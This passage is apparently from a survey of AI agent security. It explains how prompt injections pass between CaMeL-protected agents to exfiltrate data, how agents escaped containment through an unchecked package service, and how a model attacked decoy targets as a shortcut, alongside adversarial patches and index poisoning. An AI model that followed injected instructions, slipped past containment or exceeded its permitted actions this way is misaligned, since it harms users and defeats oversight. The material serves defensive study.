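A policy can also fail by misidentifying what it should block. *AGATE*, a gate that compares outgoing data with text the agent has read, is meant to stop an agent from copying a password from a file into a public record. In one of its own tests, it failed to block data that had been altered after the agent read it. It also blocked at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate work also involves copying text.

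CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when several agents cooperate. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the orchestrator got the data from a database agent. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. This instruction never reached the planners of those two agents, but it was in the summary that the orchestrator put in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the instruction and added a line that emailed the data to the outside address.

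They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such group of agents with an untrusted data source is exposed to this attack by at least one request. Their remedy is an interpreter that keeps tool results out of the instructions one agent gives another and passes those results separately as variables. In 949 tests on each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, but the argument for the remedy doesn't depend on which attacks are used.

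The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is a much more serious case of incomplete mediation. Even if the restriction on the agents' direct connections worked as designed, they could still get out through the shared package service, because nothing checked their requests to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also counts the incident as a failure of least privilege, since the agents had more access than they needed to fetch packages.

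The email assistant could have a similar gap. Suppose its developer adds a calendar tool, and the calendar service emails an invitation to everyone on a meeting's guest list. A compromised planning model could put private mail in the meeting's description and invite the attacker, and the invitation would not pass through the check on outgoing mail.

**The trusted base.** The code that enforces a policy can have bugs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where data will go. It recommends a purpose-built language with simpler rules. The trusted base can also be large. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime system designed on the assumption that the attacker may control everything the model writes. Its trusted base still includes the Python interpreter,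 the storage system, the operating system and the person who approves requests.

### What designers assume the attacker cannot do

The newer designs differ most in where they place the attacker. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) uses processors that encrypt the agent's memory to protect it from the company that hosts it. The table compares this design with three from 2026.

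| Design | Within the attacker's power | Beyond it, by assumption | Outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muruaga | Planting text, taking over one agent or tool server | Tampering with the policy services, forging signatures, acting across sessions | Bad choices among permitted actions |
| *AGATE* | Planting text, or being the user who sets the task | Changing the operator's settings or the software that intercepts actions | Recognising data after any rewriting |
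| Zhang | Controlling the model's output, tool results and generated code | Controlling the runtime system or the operating system | What a permitted recipient does with the data |
| Bodea and colleagues | Controlling the cloud provider's software | Breaking the protected hardware or the encryption | Physical attacks, leaks through timing and similar signals, deliberate overload |

A developer can't choose the row with the strongest attacker on that basis alone, because the assumptions also have to match the product. Muruaga assumes that an attack can't continue from one session to the next. The ChatGPT memory attack did continue across sessions, and the email assistant's memory would give an attacker the same opportunity.

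Muruaga's test comes close to measuring the harm from a compromised component because it inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than relying on an injection to fool the model. In AgentDojo's four applications, data theft succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the gateway and never with it. In the wider set of tests, the gateway reduced the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as changing a record, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Some of these attacks still succeed because the gateway checks the kind of action but not the details of each call, so an attack can misuse an action that the task requires. The gateway also reduced AgentDojo task completion by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings.

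These figures are still success rates over a list of attacks. They assume that the model is compromised, but not that it searches for the most harmful call the gateway will allow. The zero rate for data theft is stronger than the other figures because a proof supports it, provided the list of forbidden combinations is complete.

### Harm that breaks no rule

In the Lisbon example, the attacker can't touch the invoices but may control every word of the summary. Costa and colleagues mention an email that tells the reading model to produce an empty summary. Priya might then miss a change to the flight. The summary could also carry the "new auditor" request described earlier. The interpreter would send that summary because the user asked for one and Priya is the right recipient.

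A developer could forbid the assistant to send any text derived from untrusted email. That would protect Priya, but the assistant could no longer forward or summarise most incoming email. Showing her that the text comes from unverified emails would restrict the assistant less and leave the decision to her.

False information can also push an agent along the wrong branch of a correct plan, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. Plans for browsing the web usually include a step that closes any cookie notice. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's site. A policy is little help because the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but some versions of the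 attack got past each check. Steering an agent into something like a bank transfer would be harder, because the attacker would have to deceive it several times in a way that fits the plan.

The agent can also make mistakes when there is no attacker. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. In one of Costa and colleagues' runs, the agent saw a large payment and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. FIDES allowed this because only trusted data, the amount and the date, had influenced the decision.

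### Two objections

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers the objection that robust models, perhaps with learned guards, make security controls outside the model unnecessary. Such defences stop many attacks, and outside controls add expense, slow the system and make it less useful. But the paper argues that natural language is ambiguous, so a model's interpretation of a request is a poor basis for deciding what the model may do. A model can also behave differently from one run to the next, and small changes to the input can produce a forbidden action even when the output has no randomness.

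The point about ambiguity is weaker, because someone still has to turn the same ambiguous request into a policy, which the paper calls an open problem. A fixed rule at least gives the same answer every time, and people can read it before anything goes wrong. The point about small changes has much stronger evidence. None of the 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, but some of the newer Gray Swan attacks described earlier did succeed against the same model.

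The objection is more persuasive as an argument about lost usefulness. Someone who uses an agent to sort newsletters may sensibly prefer a robust model that completes more tasks. For a mailbox full of other people's secrets, a drop of 13 percentage points in task completion may be worth accepting to rule out a whole class of attacks.

The paper also answers the other objection, that a sufficiently capable model will escape any container. The Hugging Face incident seems to support this objection, but the paper argues that it shows only that one boundary was badly built. It also argues that explicit policies have lasting advantages. People can read them and check the enforcing code against a specification. As long as enforcement stays correct, narrowing the set of permitted actions never allows one that was already forbidden, whereas retraining a model may bring back behavior that earlier training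 had suppressed.

That reply is right about what the incident proves, but it could excuse any failure, since an engineer can always find the unchecked route after an escape. Developers need to find those routes first, which the paper concedes is difficult when containment relies on large, general-purpose services. More capable models add to the difficulty because they make flaws in the trusted base easier to find, and the guarantee gives no protection once an attacker can find one.

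The objection is therefore strongest against systems like OpenAI's, where the boundary included a complex service that nobody had designed to resist its own users. It is weaker against a single-function gateway of a few hundred lines, which engineers can inspect thoroughly, and weakest against an agent with no network connection. Few useful agents can work without a network connection, so their developers still have reason to want a model that doesn't search for ways past the boundary.

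## Learned perception, control and data structures

An attacker can put a pattern on a STOP sign that makes a road sign detection network miss the sign. Prompt injection can't affect such a network because it doesn't follow instructions. The network's output is often just a few numbers, so researchers can sometimes calculate the worst case instead of searching for it.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

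Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that earlier studies of adversarial patterns had tested only the detector, counting the video frames in which it missed the object. They tested whether the car would still stop. They printed altered STOP signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each of four detectors recognised the sign at each distance. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator, deleted detections to match the recorded rates, and counted the runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

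The most successful attack made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over the distances. None of the attacks made the car cross the line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

Part of the explanation is that the 71.2% is misleading. This detector, the older YOLO v2, missed even a clean sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate on the clean sign, averaged in the same way, is 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, it recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

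The rest of the explanation is the software that receives the detections. A tracker starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after $R$ consecutive misses. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability $m$, it misses all of a given $R$ frames with probability $m^R$. For $m = 0.6$, this is 4.7% when $R$ is 6 and about 1 in 750 million when $R$ is 40. The car also needs to detect the sign only until it starts to brake, so misses after that don't help the attacker.

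Wang and colleagues used these facts to design a better attack. They optimised the pattern for distances from where the detector first detects a sign to where the car has to brake, and weighted each apparent size of the sign as in a real approach. The table shows the results at one speed for each detector. The miss rates are averages over all distances, and each violation rate comes from ten runs.

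| Detector and speed | Misses, original attack | Misses, new attack | Violations, original attack | Violations, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, 25 mph | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, 30 mph | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, 35 mph | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 100% |

The new attack on YOLO v5 caused fewer misses than the original attack on YOLO v2, yet it made the car run the stop sign every time. At 25 mph, however, the violation rate was only 10%, even after a further improvement to the attack.

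The zero violation rates for the original attacks also depend on the rest of the car. With other tracker settings and gentler braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and about 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4. The original attack hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 30 metres, which would explain why it worked when braking was gentler. In a separate test with a patterned T-shirt that hides a pedestrian, the original attack caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and the new design caused them in 82%.

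Researchers have since found other ways in which the rest of the vehicle affects whether an attack succeeds. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. This memory should also make it easier to fake a sign, because one false detection would persist.

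In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026) dressed simulated pedestrians in clothing with adversarial patches. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two standing still. Two pedestrians moving in coordination brought it to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies an attacker who sends false data to cars that share sensor data. In simulation, hiding an obstacle led to low-speed collisions. A fake car that cut in got past the victim car's perception and prediction software, but it had no effect when it was far enough ahead, because the planner's safety margin was already large enough.

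A robust component doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle. A detector can resist every adversarial patch and still report a sign too late for the car to brake, and a steering network can take a car out of its lane if its errors are small but all in the same direction. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tested 72 kinds of disturbance to camera and lidar data, first on the models alone and then on a full-size vehicle, with more than 48 hours of driving on public roads. Some disturbances that barely affected the models caused lane departures or collisions, while others degraded the models badly but had little effect on the driving. The disturbances weren't optimised attacks, but the results show that a component's error rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the vehicle's failure rate.

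Some papers on newer defences therefore test the whole vehicle. *AdROD* (2026) presents a detector designed to resist adversarial patches and tests it in simulation against a pattern made with Wang and colleagues' method. The paper measures how far from the stop line the car stopped, and the defended versions left substantially more room than the undefended one. It tests only this scenario.

### What a taxiing aircraft needs from its camera

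Simulations of a vehicle still cover only the situations that somebody tries. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated what a network must do for the system around it to stay safe. Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a picture of a taxiway to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction.

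The method is a form of *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which proves something about one part of a system on a stated assumption about the rest. Let $M_1$ be the controller and the aircraft, $M_2$ the camera and the network, and $P$ the safety limits. The notation $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ means that any system containing $M$ satisfies $P$ if it satisfies the assumption $A$. The rule is

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \text{true},\ M_1 \parallel M_2,\ P\rangle}.$$

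If the aircraft and controller are safe under assumption $A$, and the camera and network always satisfy $A$, then the combined system is safe. The researchers calculate $A$ in four steps:

1. Check that the controller keeps the aircraft safe when every estimate is correct. This exposes faults that have nothing to do with the network.
2. Let the estimates take any value, as if an attacker chose them, and find every sequence that takes the aircraft past a limit.
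3. Work backwards from each failure to the last estimate that could have prevented it.
4. Forbid the estimates that make failure unavoidable, and allow all others.

The result is the *weakest assumption*, meaning that the modelled aircraft stays safe if and only if the network satisfies it. The calculation doesn't require analysing the network, so it works for networks of any size.

The simplest version of the model divides position into left, centre and right, and heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right, it has to turn left at once. Three estimates make the controller do this: right and pointing right, right and pointing straight, and centre and pointing right. Only the first is accurate, but all three are safe. The other six send the aircraft past a limit, including one that gets only the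 heading wrong. An ordinary accuracy score would count the two harmless errors the same as the six harmful ones.

Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't prove that the network satisfies the assumption, because the network and the camera's surroundings are too complex to model exactly. They propose checking the assumption while the aircraft moves. A monitor written in ordinary code, much like a reference monitor, follows the sequence of estimates and aborts as soon as the sequence leaves the permitted set. It relies on the known starting point and on how the controller responds to each estimate. It can't compare an estimate with the true position, because the aircraft needs the network to find that position.

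The monitor is small. With 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, while the assumption had 301 and took 82 seconds to compute on a laptop.

The network's average accuracy still matters, because it determines how often the monitor aborts. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, the researchers calculated that the chance of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, but does so more slowly if the network is more accurate. The error rate also depends on the aircraft's position. In their published model, the network recognises a centred aircraft 96% of the time, but one on the left only 32% of the time. Overall accuracy could be high simply because most of the test images show centred aircraft.

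The safety proof applies to the model, which has no wind and treats every turn as a fixed change in position and heading. A gust could push a real aircraft sideways past a limit even if no forbidden estimate occurred.

### When the monitor takes over

In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, an abort ends the run. A real vehicle needs a *fallback controller*, a simpler controller that takes over when the monitor aborts normal operation. On a taxiway, the fallback might only apply the brakes, but in flight it has to keep the aircraft flying.

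The handover has to happen while the fallback can still prevent the accident. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second, pointing 10 degrees away from the centre line, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 12.5 metres before it stops, moving about 2.2 metres sideways. To stay within 8 metres of the line, it has to start braking by the time it is 5.8 metres away, so a monitor set to react at 8 metres would detect every violation too late to prevent it.

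The fallback also needs information the attacker can't falsify. If it steers by the same camera network, an attacker who controls the estimates also controls the fallback. Braking in a straight line needs no estimate of position, which is one reason to prefer it where stopping is safe. Even then, an attacker can deliberately cause a forbidden estimate so that the aircraft stops and blocks the taxiway. Evaluators therefore have to count unnecessary stops as well as accidents.

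### Learned indexes

A database uses an index to find records by a key such as a customer number. A lookup in a B-tree, the most common kind of index, takes a number of steps logarithmic in the number of keys, whatever the keys are. A *learned index* fits a model to the sorted keys, predicts where a key should be, and then searches near that position. The search corrects errors in the prediction, so a bad model doesn't make the index return the wrong record. But it can use extra time and memory, and it can leak information if several users share the index.

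*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020) was the first study of attacks on these indexes. It uses *poisoning*, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the data a model learns from. Each inserted key moves all later keys one place along, so a few insertions can distort much of the model. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, reports that this increases prediction error by up to 24 to 70 times for an early design.

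The PGM-index is a newer design with worst-case guarantees. It approximates the positions of the keys with as few straight segments as possible while keeping every prediction within a fixed error. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026), the attacker knows all the existing keys and adds new ones before the database builds the index. In a small example, two added keys turn one segment into three. On larger datasets, poisoning 10% of the keys increased the number of segments and the size of the index by up to 120 times.

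They also calculated an upper bound on what any choice of added keys could achieve. If their attack produces $m$ segments and the worst possible attack produces $W$, then on every dataset they tested

$$m \le W \le 1.92\,m.$$

An adaptive attack on a language model gives only a lower bound on the worst case. For the index, there is also an upper bound, so a database administrator knows that no choice of keys can make it even twice as large as the known attack does. The attack should affect speed much less than size, because lookup time grows with the logarithm of the number of segments. Having 120 times as many segments would add about seven steps to a search, although a larger index can also slow memory access.

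Results for ALEX, an index that adapts as users add keys, depend heavily on the threat model. When Jue added up to 20% more keys before building the index, lookups became at most 1.03 times slower. Adding keys in batches while the index was in use made lookups up to 2.8 times slower. Keys chosen at random often did as much damage as keys chosen with full knowledge of the index, so some ordinary patterns of growth might cause similar slowdowns.

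*Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier and far more damaging attack on the same index, which repeatedly inserted keys just below the previous ones. Each time the part of ALEX receiving these keys filled up, it split in two, and continued splitting could double the memory reserved for pointers while most of the space stayed unused. ALEX ran out of memory and crashed after 14 seconds on a computer with 16 gigabytes, and after 12 to 15 minutes on one with 512. Ordinary insertions on the larger machine used little more than 10 gigabytes. Jue measured lookup speed in attacks that used at most 200,000 keys, whereas the 14-second crash took 14 million insertions. A developer who tested only lookup speed on a modest number of keys could therefore miss the crash.

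Schuster and colleagues recommend examining a learned system in three steps. The first is to find what information the learned component introduces into the system and which worst-case guarantees it removes. The second is to consider the known attacks on such a component, including misleading inputs, poisoned training data and leaks of that data. The third is to work out what those attacks would let someone do to the whole system.

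This approach revealed a problem in the PGM-index that its speed guarantees don't cover. The structure of the index depends on all users' keys, so an attacker can learn about other users' keys by timing their own lookups. In one test, those lookups took 330 nanoseconds on average with one set of victim keys and 276 with another. A B-tree took about 185 in both cases. The researchers also attacked BAO, a program that learns how best to run database queries, and inferred from its speed whether somebody had recently run a particular query. For a quarter of the queries they tested, more than 90% of the attack's positive results were correct, but at that precision it detected only about a quarter of the cases in which the query had recently been run.

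### A guarantee for bad predictions

Some algorithms can use a prediction and still limit how badly they perform if it is wrong. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper) illustrates this with the *ski-rental problem*. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for $b$, without knowing how many days $x$ the skiing will last. With perfect foresight, the cost would be $\min(b,x)$. Without a prediction, the skier can rent for $b-1$ days and then buy, which never costs more than twice that.

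Suppose a model predicts $y$ days of skiing. A skier who trusts it completely buys at once if $y \ge b$ and otherwise rents forever. This is optimal when the prediction is right, but there is no limit to the loss when it is wrong. If skis cost 100 days' rent, the model predicts 10 days and the skier goes for 10,000, renting costs 100 times as much as buying.

Kumar and colleagues' algorithm relies only partly on the prediction. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how much, with lower values meaning more reliance. The skier buys at the start of day $\lceil \lambda b \rceil$ if $y \ge b$, and day $\lceil b/\lambda \rceil$ otherwise. The table shows this for $b = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

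| Prediction | Decision | Highest cost if the prediction is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | Buy on day 50 | 149 instead of 100, or 1.49 times the optimum | Skiing ends on day 50: 149 instead of 50, or 2.98 times |
| Fewer than 100 days | Buy on day 200 | The optimum | Skiing lasts at least 200 days: 299 instead of 100, or 2.99 times |

In general, the cost is at most $1+\lambda$ times the optimum if the prediction is right, a property called *consistency*, and at most $1+1/\lambda$ times if it is arbitrarily wrong, called *robustness*. For $\lambda = 0.5$ these are 1.5 and 3. Trusting the model more, with $\lambda = 0.1$, gives 1.1 and 11. Small errors cost less than the maximum. If the prediction is off by $\eta$ days and the optimum cost is $\text{OPT}$, the ratio is also at most

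$$1+\lambda+\frac{\eta}{(1-\lambda)\,\text{OPT}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and an optimum of 100, an error of 10 days therefore raises the bound from 1.5 to 1.7.

Kumar and colleagues also measured average performance over 10,000 simulated seasons with random lengths and random prediction errors. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the algorithm did better on average than the rule without predictions, even when the errors were large. That average does not measure the cost when someone deliberately falsifies the prediction. The robustness bound covers that case because it holds even if the predictor is compromised. The skier pays at most three times the optimum, whatever $y$ the attacker chooses.

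The pair of numbers also gives a bound on the average for a predictor of any accuracy. If the prediction is right in a share $q$ of seasons, the average ratio is at most

$$1.5\,q + 3\,(1-q).$$

For a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the average is 1.65. The average falls below 2, the guarantee without predictions, when the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. An average of 1.65 is not enough to work out the worst case.

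Kumar and colleagues also prove consistency and robustness bounds for scheduling jobs of unknown length on one machine. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) notes that others have since extended the ski-rental result.

Choosing the purchase day at random gives a better trade-off. For skis that cost 100, Kumar and colleagues' randomised algorithm can guarantee an expected cost of about 1.22 times the optimum when the prediction is right and about 3.1 times when it is wrong. The second figure includes a correction to the 2018 paper, which raised the worst case by 1% at this price. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't see the random choice. If the algorithm buys on the first day and the attacker can then end the season, the skier has paid 100 for skis that would have cost 1 to rent.

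## How conditional claims of robustness mislead in reports

Kumar and colleagues gave their skier two figures, one for a right prediction and one for a wrong one, so the skier knows what happens when the condition behind the better figure fails. AI developers' reports often contain both kinds of figure, but the better one is easier to repeat. A *conditional claim* is a claim of robustness that holds only under certain conditions, stated or not. If a headline omits a condition given in the results table, readers can wrongly conclude that a system is safe, even though nothing they were told is untrue.

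### What a success rate depends on

A published attack success rate depends on the interface through which the attack arrives, the attacks used, the number of attempts, the safeguards, the model's settings, and the components the testers assume will work. Changing one of these can change the rate severalfold. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

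| Condition | Model and test | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Opus 4.8, share of attempts | 7.0% in coding | 31.5% in a browser |
| Attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol, within 15 attempts | 20.0% with 1,130 attacks | 27.0% with 1,810 attacks |
| Attempts | Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0% with one | 57.5% with 200 |
| Safeguards | Opus 4.8, browser | 0.5% with them | 31.5% without |
| Settings | Opus 4.8, browser | 17.8% without reasoning first | 31.5% with reasoning |
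| Components assumed to work | Opus 5, browser | 0% with two safeguards running | No figure for one of them failing |

The coding and browser tests in the first row used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable. The same setting can also have opposite effects in the two environments. Letting Opus 4.8 reason before acting raised the attack success rate in the browser but lowered it in coding, from 17.4% to 7.0%.

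The last row concerns *auto mode*, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for agents that use a browser. It combines probes, which look for hidden instructions in incoming material, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic writes that the two fail independently because they act at different points. That doesn't follow, because the same attack may get past both, just as one message may defeat both the email assistant's guard and its planning model. The browser results cover only the cases where both safeguards are on or both are off, so a reader can't work out how often the classifier stops an attack that the probes have missed.

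### Opus 4.8 and the users without safeguards

The browser test of Opus 4.8 used 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the environments. With safeguards, these rates fell to 0.5% and 3.9%. Anthropic reported all four rates in the same table.

According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% figure applies to Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. VentureBeat also reports that the model comes without the safeguards when other companies build it into their own software through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

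Let $s_c$ be the share of use that takes place under conditions $c$, and $r_c$ the attack success rate under those conditions. The average rate is

$$\bar r = \sum_c s_c\, r_c.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of browser use lacks the safeguards. The average is then

$$0.2 \times 31.5\% + 0.8 \times 0.5\% = 6.7\%.$$

That is 13 times the rate with safeguards, and the unprotected fifth accounts for 94% of the successful attacks. An attacker who can choose a target doesn't face the average. By picking a company that built its agent on the API and added no guard of its own, the attacker gets

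$$\max_c r_c = 31.5\%.$$

Reducing the unprotected share from 20% to 1% would lower the average to 0.8%, but this attacker would be just as likely to succeed as long as they could still find an unprotected target.

VentureBeat describes the 31.5% as the success rate of an attacker that adapted in real time. But Anthropic explains below the table that the testers developed the attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and then reused them on the others. It warns that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. An attacker who adapted to Opus 4.8 might therefore have succeeded more often. VentureBeat's article omits the reuse of attacks, even though it is a careful comparison that advises buyers to ask about exactly such details.

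Anthropic's summary is also less precise than its tables. Anthropic writes in the introduction to the prompt injection results that safeguards bring Opus 4.8 in line with Opus 4.7. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, with both models reasoning first.

| Test | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 4.7, no safeguards | Opus 4.7, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
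| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 2.34% | 0.43% |
| Graphical interface | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.46% | 0.61% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 40.0% | 4.2% |

In coding, the claim holds if the reader compares the protected Opus 4.8 with an unprotected Opus 4.7. With both protected, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about five times as often. Anthropic calls this a slight regression and justifies it by fewer false alarms. In the browser, the protected Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7, though the attacks had been aimed at the older model. In the graphical interface, attacks on the protected Opus 4.8 succeeded 11 times as often as on the unprotected Opus 4.7. The summary would mislead someone choosing a model to operate a desktop.

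### The zero for Opus 5

In July, Anthropic reported that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. The Decoder covered the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article's first paragraph reports the zero success rate, and its second explains that this applies only with auto mode and that 3.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. The article is accurate, and "may" is a fair hedge, but somebody who reads only the headline won't learn that the result depends on a setting.

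By the rule of three, no successes in 129 scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/129, or 2.3%, on the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The 1,290 attempts don't justify a bound ten times lower, because ten attempts in the same scenario aren't independent.

The 2.3% doesn't apply to real use because the scenarios weren't a random sample of it. Anthropic chose scenarios with strong attacks that the model was certain to see. An ordinary user visits mostly harmless pages and should face a lower risk. But a malicious page designed specifically to defeat auto mode could succeed more often than any attack in the sample.

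Nobody seems to have designed the test attacks that way. The July card gives the same results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards as the May card, in the same number of environments, so Anthropic probably reused the attacks developed against Opus 4.7. Earlier in that part of the July card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security" and describes its own tests as measuring attackers who refine their attacks as they interact with the model. By the time of Opus 5, the browser test appears to have become a fixed set of the kind it warns about. However, the old attacks still succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. A live competition in which people attack Opus 5 directly was still in preparation when Anthropic published the card.

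The comparison also leaves out the configuration that many people use. Cowork always runs the probes, and auto mode adds the classifier. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with everything off and with auto mode on, but not with the probes alone, because it wanted to compare the model's own behaviour with its safest set-up. That is a reasonable research question, but a Cowork user without auto mode can only guess that the rate is between zero and 3.7%.

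Results from other interfaces give further reason for caution. With probes on, an automated attacker still succeeded against Opus 5 in 4 of 40 coding scenarios and 1 of 14 graphical-interface scenarios. The Decoder limits its headline to browsers but also calls prompt injection the biggest security flaw in AI agents, which include coding agents.

Choosing a favorable comparison can improve how a result looks as much as omitting a condition. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most robust Opus model to date for several uses, including the graphical interface, where the attack success rate fell from 7.14% for Opus 4.8 to 0.54%. The July table omits Opus 4.7, which had a rate of 0.46% in the May card. For both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, the successes came from a single scenario, and the difference between their rates is about two successes in 2,800 attempts. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.7 with probes on,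 but without them its large improvement over Opus 4.8 mostly reversed the decline in robustness from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

### Six figures from OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its prompt injection tests between models and often reports the share of attacks that failed, so the table converts every result into the share that succeeded. The figures for GPT-5.5 and its predecessor come from VentureBeat, and those for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rest come from the Astra card. Here a direct attack comes from the user, who tries to override the developer's instructions, and an indirect attack is hidden in material the model reads.

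| Model | Attacks | Published result | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Known attacks through connected services | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connected services | 0.963 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, by GPT-Red | About 0.05% | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, by GPT-Red | 96.23% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct, by GPT-Red | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect, by GPT-Red | 99.79% | 0.21% |

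Reporting the share of attacks that fail makes a large change in the share that succeed look small. GPT-5.5's score was only 0.035 lower than its predecessor's, but the share of successful attacks rose about eighteenfold. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI didn't describe the lower score as a regression.

The scores of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 and 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly equal but come from very different tests. The first covers attacks OpenAI already knew, in one kind of connection. The second covers attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, across several environments. OpenAI has since retired the older test because recent models had saturated it, so no figure shows how Astra compares with GPT-5.5 on it. Retiring a test that no longer separates models is sensible, and Anthropic has done it too, but readers then lose a series of scores in which they might notice a decline.

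The 0.05% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is the easiest figure to misuse. For the email assistant, the relevant figure is the indirect rate, which is about 75 times higher. TechRepublic distinguished the two rates and explained that neither is the probability of a breach in real use.

Changing the attacks can even reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, so Luna looked the safest. On Gray Swan's attacks, reported in the Opus 5 card, the success rate within 15 attempts was more than twice as high against Luna as against Sol. A developer could truthfully recommend either Sol or Luna as the more robust model by citing only one of these results.

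OpenAI also published Astra's result on Gray Swan's test. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is about a threefold improvement, compared with about eighteenfold on GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Since OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, Gray Swan's attacks are probably the better guide to attacks by outsiders. The 8.5% isn't directly comparable to the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, because OpenAI's figure comes from a larger set that includes newer attacks. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic's figure is for a model without them.

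OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, summarizes these results by saying that Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor. This is true on every test in the card. But the statement gives no figures and doesn't mention the attacks, so it could describe a fall from 27.0% to 8.5% or one from 3.77% to 0.21%.

OpenAI is more careful elsewhere in the card. One test placed decoy targets around difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack them as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Directly after this result, OpenAI writes that it doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. On September 9, six days after release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of what these tests can show and edited the opening summary to refer readers to the limitations. The version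 of that summary in the *Safety overview* lacks this reference.

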